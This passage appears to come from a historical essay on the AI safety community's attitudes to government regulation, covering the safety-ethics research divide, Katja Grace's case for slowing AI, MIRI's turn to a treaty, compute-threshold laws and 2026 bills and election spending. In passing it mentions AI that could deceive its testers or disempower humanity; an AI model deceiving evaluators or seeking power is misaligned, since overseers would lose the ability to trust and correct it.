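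Finally, people may work on related problems in a field of their own. Legal scholars had We Robot, an annual conference on law and robotics that Calo helped to start. Robohub's *Considering the future of law and robotics* (2016) describes the fifth meeting, in Miami, where people from ten countries discussed how robots in homes, hospitals and wars might disrupt existing law. Its supporters that year included Microsoft and Epic.org, the website of a group that campaigns for privacy. Civil society thus helped pay for We Robot, though it was absent from the meetings on superintelligence.

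Researchers on bias and accountability started later, holding their first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in Montreal in December 2014, a few weeks before the Puerto Rico conference. None of the 77 biographies mentions algorithmic bias or discrimination. FLI could easily have overlooked such a new workshop, and its participants might not have wanted to spend a weekend on superintelligence. But both groups were worried about harm from machine learning, and they began organising separately at almost the same time.

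### Research on the field's culture and its divide from AI ethics

In a 2024 paper, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's CITP examine four activities that help the AI safety community sustain itself: forecasting, safety research, prize competitions, and community-building through online forums and careers advice. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and that the community's members then carry their ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

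Ahmed and colleagues call AI safety an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Haas's stricter definition also required shared causal beliefs and a shared policy aim. A group could therefore meet the looser definition even if its members disagreed completely about the state. Ahmed and colleagues drew much of their evidence from the 2020s, after the field had acquired rich donors, and chose not to study parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth. Their paper explains how people enter the field better than it explains why others stay out.

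The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who are far more critical, coined the name TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their abstract on the DAIR Institute's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, they trace the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement.

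In a summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) lists three kinds of evidence: writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Gebru and Torres use this evidence to argue that the seven ideologies share an ancestry, many of the same people, and discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ. They also argue that companies talk about existential risk to present themselves as guardians of humanity and so avoid answering for harm they have already done. They want developers to build systems with a defined purpose, because nobody can design proper safety tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

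The argument about testing is worth taking seriously whatever one thinks of the history. The history supports some of Gebru and Torres's claims better than others. The same people did move from the Extropians list to SL4, FHI and MIRI, and a few rich donors paid for much of the work. But writings by leading figures are poor evidence of what most members believed, and Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who works on AGI shares these ideologies. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative at all. It is little help in predicting views on regulation, because Hughes and Max More were both transhumanists but disagreed about the state.

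Work from 2025 and 2026 concentrates on the divide between safety research and ethics research. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 45% matched only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and 9% both. They then mapped co-authorship, leaving out authors with a single paper.

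About 83% of collaborations stayed within one side. The links between the sides were fragile, since 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of them. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from their analysis, the share of collaborations within one side rose to about 91%.

These figures make the divide look slightly cleaner than it is. By the same scoring, 51% of authors in the network had a mixed record, and one paper with a keyword from each list was enough to qualify. The study also omits preprints and blog posts, although Transformer reports that many alignment researchers publish first, or mainly, on LessWrong. Including those posts would probably make the divide look wider. Because the data begin in 2020, they cannot show whether the separate beginnings of 2014 and 2015 caused the divide.

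Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked at what the arguments leave out. They searched two academic databases for work on existential risk from AI and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers, and at least two of them read each paper. They found many bold claims about what AI might become but little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies, the subjects that lawyers and political scientists would be most likely to raise. But the sample excludes the books, blogs and institute reports in which MIRI, FHI and their circle did much of their thinking. Bareis and colleagues also began with a low opinion of the debate, which may have affected how they read the papers.

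*What Is AI Safety?*, a paper by philosophers, argues that a field's boundaries help determine whom outsiders treat as experts and include in political discussions. If "AI safety" means only catastrophe, a legislator who asks for safety experts will not hear from anyone who studies bias or privacy. The paper favours including both kinds of researcher. The problem fits Gieryn's account of boundaries, though a boundary can exclude people without anyone intending it to.

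### What the field's defenders can answer

One explanation for who took part is that small fields without money recruit whomever they can. According to Transformer, people in AI safety worked almost alone for close to a decade and had a small pool to draw on. Emerson said in 2007 that only a small group of scientists understood the central issues, and that he had created the Summit to widen the discussion. This shortage of people and money explains the email lists well and the Summits fairly well. It explains Puerto Rico less well, because the organisers could attract Elon Musk and eleven people from Google and could presumably have found a regulator or a union economist.

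Outsiders also often dismissed the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor, told Transformer that until recently most academics had considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, another researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel about religious recruiters, and Horvitz had made much the same comparison in 2009. Those who ridiculed the subject had little reason to complain about not being invited to its conferences, but this applies mostly to academics in AI, since regulators, unions and consumer groups had seldom had the chance to dismiss it.

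Some of the isolation was voluntary. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual academic venues. One was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

The third reply is that people who attend the same events may not share political views, and the early record strongly supports this. A 2002 poll of the Extropians showed that even they were politically divided. Thiel and Hughes spoke at the same Summit, and nobody could infer one's views from the other's presence.

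### Whether different people would have wanted more regulation

The attendance counts don't show whether more lawyers would have changed the conclusions, and profession is a poor guide to views on regulation. The law professor John McGinnis opposed regulating AI, while the judge Richard Posner favoured regulating dangerous research. Among the Puerto Rico attendees, Vladeck had enforced consumer law, and Walker advised a company that had to obey it. Ten more lawyers might have changed the quality of the discussion more than its conclusion.

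Had more researchers on bias and accountability been present, someone would probably have pressed for binding rules. Roytburg and Miller describe that field as favouring strong regulatory oversight and public participation over purely technical remedies. But these researchers would have wanted rules for systems already in use, and many of them think that worrying about superintelligence diverts money and attention from people whom AI harms today. A broader meeting might therefore have produced more support for regulation but less interest in superintelligence, the danger that had brought the AI safety field together.

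The arms-control campaigners are the best evidence that newcomers could make a difference. FLI backed a ban on autonomous weapons within months of Roff's talk in Puerto Rico. But the ban also suited AI researchers, so it is hard to know how much the campaigners' presence mattered.

The field's attitude to government may have shaped the guest lists, rather than the reverse. People who already expected the solution to come from engineering had good reason to invite engineers. Comparing similar meetings with and without lawyers or officials might distinguish the two explanations, but the field held too few meetings before 2016 for this comparison.

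## What carried over into policy work, 2016–2026

If people's attitudes to government affected whom they invited to the early meetings, they might also have affected what the field did after 2015, when it had more money and easier access to officials. For about seven years the field mostly studied policy and advised governments privately. In 2023 many of its members began publicly asking governments for binding rules, and MIRI, which had argued against regulation in 2001, asked for a worldwide halt.

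Showing that early views had a lasting influence requires evidence of how they were passed on, as well as a resemblance between old and new arguments. They could have been passed on through people who stayed in the field, funding that followed those people's opinions, texts that newcomers read or habits that newcomers copied. Other factors could also explain why regulation got little attention in the early years. AI may have been too weak to legislate about, funders may have been cautious for their own reasons, or AI companies may have gained influence over the people who worried about them.

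### Research and private advice, 2015–2022

*Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) is a good record of the cautious view. This review by GiveWell, the organisation from which Open Philanthropy grew, argued that campaigning for regulation would be "premature" because people still understood the risks and the policy options poorly.

Like Open Philanthropy when it supported FLI's grants that year, they guessed that funding AI safety work would make unnecessary laws less likely. They expected careful policy research to show whether rules were needed and to improve any that came anyway. Technical research seemed safest, because if computer scientists appeared to take the dangers seriously, this "would decrease the perceived need for regulation".

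That last argument is close to what Gieryn called the protection of autonomy, because it implies that less demand for rules is a benefit whether or not the danger has also fallen. But caution explains the reviewers' position better than hostility to government does. They accepted that the world might need regulation, they called their own review shallow, and a new funder had good reason not to back a political cause it had hardly studied.

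The review shows one link between the early network and later policy work, because GiveWell relied on people from that network. Dario Amodei was a scientific adviser, and Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, had become a research analyst. Muehlhauser later spent years running Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, which paid people to work on policy.

Much of that money went to research and expert advice. From about 2017, FHI built up an AI governance group that later became an independent centre. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in Washington. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had worked at FHI and run a research agency for the American intelligence services. He joined the White House staff in 2021. The Georgetown centre's researchers had recommended export controls on chipmaking equipment,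 and the US government imposed wide controls on chips and equipment in October 2022.

This is much closer to Haas's account of experts taking government posts than anything the field did before 2015. The export controls can't be credited to AI safety, because they had many other supporters, who cared more about China's army than about superintelligence. But the people who paid for this work evidently did not think the state was useless.

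They seldom campaigned in public, however. *Big Picture AI Safety* draws on interviews with 17 experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Three of them said the field had underestimated public opinion and legislation, which most people in it had long considered a dead end. One of the three, Jamie Bernardi, blamed a general mistrust of governments among rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that people wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work.

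These are the memories of a few critics, and nobody from MIRI was available to reply. Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* says people also kept quiet because they feared publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. That fear had some basis, since Bostrom's bestseller helped inspire OpenAI. Even someone who trusted Congress completely would have had this reason to avoid the newspapers.

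### Katja Grace's list of reasons

The best evidence that old objections survived is Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). Grace complained that people around her who expected AI to kill everyone still dismissed any attempt to slow it down. She collected the reasons she had heard, some from a post by Scott Alexander, and answered them. She knew the circle well, having earlier written MIRI's study of the biologists' Asilomar conference.

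| Reason Grace had heard | An earlier version | Her reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators do not understand advanced AI | Yudkowsky on Congress, 2001 | Ignorant rules still slow things down |
| If careful people slow down, reckless ones win | Yudkowsky on bans, 2001 | Winning is worthless if the AI kills the winner |
| A rule that misses some projects is worthless | Foresight's guidelines, 2000 | Even a delay of a year or two may help |
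| Nobody can coordinate the whole world | Yudkowsky on unanimous strategies, 2008 | Many countries have avoided cloning humans without an explicit agreement |
| Campaigning would betray friends who build AI | Perhaps FLI's care not to alarm researchers, January 2015 | Many of them are worried too, and none has a right to endanger the world |

Four of the five objections are at least fourteen years older than her essay. The fifth, about betraying friends, is newer, because the Singularity Institute had few friends in AI companies in 2001.

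Her answer about ignorant regulators is clever, but she concedes the old premise. She argued that obstructing something takes less understanding than making it work well. One of her examples was a US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that clumsy rules can delay a technology for decades, and how much harm the delay can do. Her answer therefore works only for someone who wants delay for its own sake. A clumsy law might also slow safety research.

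She dealt with the arms race more carefully, using a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build AI, at a cost of 1 unit. If only one builds, it takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs each player 10 units. The first player can then expect these results:

| | The other builds | The other does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
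| **Do not build** | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If each trusts the other not to build, neither has a reason to start, whereas in an ordinary arms race each would build regardless of what the other did.

The result depends heavily on the 50%. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, a player that builds alone can expect:

10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1 = 9 − 20*p*

The expected gain from building alone is positive whenever *p* is below 45%. Grace reported that the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction at 5–10%, and at those odds her game is an ordinary arms race. But she treated extinction as no worse than losing 10 units to a rival. If extinction is instead a loss of 100 units, the expected gain is 9 − 110*p*, which falls to zero when *p* reaches about 8%.

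Grace admitted that she had made up her numbers, and claimed only that nobody should assume racing was sensible. Her game supports that claim and also gives governments a useful role, because each player needs to know that the other is not building in secret.

Grace warned that she had seen only a small part of a large community. Still, the explanation that AI was too weak to legislate about shows only why legislators ignored the subject, not why the people in her essay who already expected a catastrophe refused to consider delay. She also quoted Yudkowsky in 2022 saying that graphics chips were everywhere, and that five other groups would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. He thought leading developers would gain only a little time by holding back unless progress in computing stopped worldwide. He had made much the same case against bans in 2001.

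### The public turn to governments in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks before Grace's essay appeared. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Musk and Stuart Russell signed it. Both had also signed the January 2015 letter, which made no requests of governments.

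Yudkowsky, who in 2000 had advised programmers to evade regulation, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later, in *TIME*, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He wanted states to track every advanced chip, set a ceiling on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved, and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement.

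Others began to draft treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and noted that few people had tried to write a concrete proposal. Hibbard and Grant Wilson were among the few who had.

Amodei, who had thought a pause premature, later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He argued that the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently, so studying them to understand dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Evan Hubinger, one of the 17 experts, agreed that useful experiments had only recently become possible.

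This is a serious version of the explanation that AI was too weak, but it covers only one use of the time a pause would have provided. Governments could also have used that time to learn how to inspect data centres or to negotiate with one another, and neither requires having a dangerous model to study. Amodei also had an interest in the conclusion, because the pause would have applied to the company he ran.

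### MIRI's reversal

MIRI is the strongest evidence that the early attitudes did not last. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) put this aim under the heading "Shut it Down".

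Bourgon said MIRI had lost hope that a technical solution would come in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of its staff had expected. The public and politicians had also been more receptive than MIRI expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking participants how likely AI was to cause doomsday, and senators took notes. Bourgon still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

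| Question | Singularity Institute, 2001 | MIRI, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a careful team make superhuman AI safe? | Yes, with perhaps a tenth more work | Nobody knows how, and learning may take decades |
| Does it matter who builds it first? | Yes, a great deal | Hardly, because it would probably kill everyone |
| Could someone build it in secret despite a ban? | Yes, in the end even a lone hacker | Not soon, because it takes thousands of special chips |
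| Will politicians listen? | Not in time to rely on them | More than MIRI had expected |
| Can officials judge whether an AI is safe? | No | No |

The last answer did not change. In its 2025 draft treaty, MIRI wrote that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". Bourgon had also noted that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to continue. In 2001 this was a reason to keep governments out, but by 2025 it had become a reason to prefer a ban to licences, since a ban does not require regulators to make that judgement.

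MIRI also still expected a version of the hard takeoff, in which AI able to do AI research might produce something far beyond human ability within months or a few years. It reversed its position on regulation mostly because it changed its mind about how hard safety is and how much hardware AI needs. Like Yudkowsky's remarks in 1999, this suggests that the case against regulation was based more on beliefs about AI than on a dislike of the state.

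The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. If 16 such chips ran at 40% of their top speed, about 10^15 operations a second each, they would take about five years to reach the banned level:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

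They would exceed the approval level in about 18 days, so a small group could cheat at that scale but could hardly train a banned model.

MIRI cited an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three every year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 10^24 in a little over four years, and home computers would eventually become dangerous. MIRI therefore wanted states to restrict some AI research as well, and to check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. It still worried about a lone hacker building dangerous AI at home, and now saw that risk as a reason to stop AI development early.

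MIRI admitted that the treaty would mean giving up useful technology, giving governments powers they might abuse, and losing the American lead, and that governments did not yet have the will to sign one. In a footnote to Bourgon's announcement, one MIRI staff member disagreed with the new strategy, arguing that MIRI was better at research and should help regulators develop safety standards. A reader predicted that MIRI would fail in politics and discourage people from technical work.

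The early view had a lasting effect despite the reversal. Bourgon wrote that the difficulty of enforcing a treaty was so obvious that MIRI had put much more hope in technical solutions "until recently". By MIRI's own account, then, a doubt it had published in 2001 still guided its priorities about twenty years later. The doubt stopped guiding them within about a year, once better models and a more receptive public had changed the alternatives.

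### Laws based on computing power

Most laws that AI safety groups supported were much milder than MIRI's treaty, but many also used a computing threshold to determine whom they covered.

| Rule | Training computation | What it requires or would have required |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023; revoked January 2025 | 10^26 operations | Report training and safety tests to the government |
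| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
| California's SB 1047; vetoed September 2024 | 10^26, at a cost above $100 million | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire auditors |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | Report critical incidents; the largest developers must also publish safety plans |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | 10^22 and 10^24 | Get approval above the first; stop at the second |

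The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, co-sponsored SB 1047. Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI opposed it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it partly because a law limited to the largest models might give people false confidence about smaller ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and which Anthropic had endorsed.

The four government measures use the threshold mainly to determine who has to write plans and reports, while MIRI's treaty uses it to determine what nobody may do. A badly chosen threshold does less harm in the government measures, because a company that should have been exempt only has to do some paperwork. MIRI's ban would begin at a hundredth of California's threshold, which is less computation than went into some models that anyone can already download.

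Around 2020, researchers showed that language models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computation. Regulators also needed a measure that companies could calculate before training, and a cutoff that would spare small firms. These reasons explain the computing thresholds better than Hibbard's old limit on computing speed or the field's preference for technical solutions.

### Bans, disclosure and pacing in late 2026

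By autumn 2026, people who worried about advanced AI disagreed mainly about what kind of intervention they wanted. Some wanted a ban, and others wanted companies to disclose more and test more. Some companies proposed to slow down and asked for laws requiring their rivals to do the same.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the clearest proposal for a ban in September. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Companies that broke the law could face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress and that President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight, including from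 Amodei, Altman and Musk.

Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence without a compute threshold, as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition addresses the danger directly, but its first part is loose enough that a court might apply it to models already on sale. Applying the second part requires tests of the kind that Yudkowsky thought a deceptive AI could pass. MIRI preferred to limit training because, once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control everyone who can run it.

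The bill may be linked to the old network. According to Transformer, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, met Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026. The meeting does not show that they influenced the bill's text, and Sanders had long distrusted billionaires and their companies.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, also endorsed it. Their support is hard to explain as a defence of their profession's autonomy, because they were asking the state to forbid what their employers were trying to build.

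Amodei wanted something between a ban and disclosure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposed a law with five elements:

- risk assessments;
- compulsory testing and audits;
- outside evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access;
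- a speed limit on using AI to build better AI;
- government powers to pace the most advanced development.

Under Dario Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even one that a company used only internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as also wanting states to stay free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm.

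Amodei's position is much closer to Altman's blog post of March 2015, which he had read in draft, than to the Singularity Institute's position. The evaluators resemble the inspectors Hibbard wanted to place in design teams, though Amodei's precedent was the supervisors who work inside banks. His fear of authoritarian states recalls the old argument that a ban would deliver AI to the wrong people, but that fear is also common in Washington, so he may not have learned it from Yudkowsky.

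Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed training its next model, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It also decided to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed these steps but estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since other research would continue. The compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

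Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wanted a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to reach a deal with China. They thought making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than America's lead. Mowshowitz objected to Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread to its competitors. He argued that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to keep its lead, and he considered even its standards inadequate. As in MIRI's case, they disagreed over policy largely because they disagreed about how hard safety is.

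AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections. OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed super PACs (political committees that can raise unlimited money) that sought to block state AI laws and punish the legislators who proposed them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). The main network of these super PACs was Leading the Future. A rival network, Public First, supported regulation and had received $20 million from Anthropic.

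Sledge (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against candidate Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost, but said the spending had drawn attention to AI.

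The opponents of regulation did worse in the November midterms. Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that most Republicans with AI super PAC support lost. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White counted $250 million from AI and cryptocurrency groups combined and found that most of their money in competitive races had gone to losing candidates. These sums show that the strongest organised opposition to AI laws in 2026 came from companies and investors rather than from Yudkowsky's early readers.

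### How much the early attitudes explain

Distrust of legislators is the early view most likely to have lasted. It probably spread in two ways, through Yudkowsky's continued writing and through newcomers learning the field's arguments partly from him. Four of the 17 experts complained that people in AI safety did not think enough for themselves, and some of them named Yudkowsky among the few leaders whose views others adopted. The distrust was still strong in Grace's circle in 2022, when people who expected disaster would not discuss delay. Funders' caution doesn't fully explain that, because people can discuss an idea without funding. But Open Philanthropy still paid for expert advice to governments, and in 2023 many people quickly abandoned the main conclusion they had drawn from the distrust.

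The preference for insiders probably persisted out of habit, and funding reinforced it. The Puerto Rico meeting was private, and the big policy grants went to experts who could talk to officials. There are also good arguments for working this way. The commentator Anton Leicht, in an interview with Transformer, feared that a mass movement would drop existential risk in favour of more popular causes. In a 2025 poll, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI, which supports his view. His opponent Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, calls this "anti-politics" and replies that Congress will listen to whichever groups turn up. Leicht could have reached his position without any influence from the mailing lists.

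The field's ties to AI companies began later than the lists. They grew through DeepMind, the Puerto Rico conference and OpenAI, and then through money and jobs. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. Three of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field was too close to the companies, and five thought the existence of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic was probably bad. The researcher Daniel Filan compared the situation to people who worry about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

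The early network helped to create the companies, so it is hard to separate its influence from theirs. Jobs and investments gave people new reasons to avoid a fight over regulation, whatever they had believed before, but opinions still differed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the main funders of the campaign against state AI laws, while an OpenAI safety researcher endorsed a bill that could send people to prison for building superintelligence.
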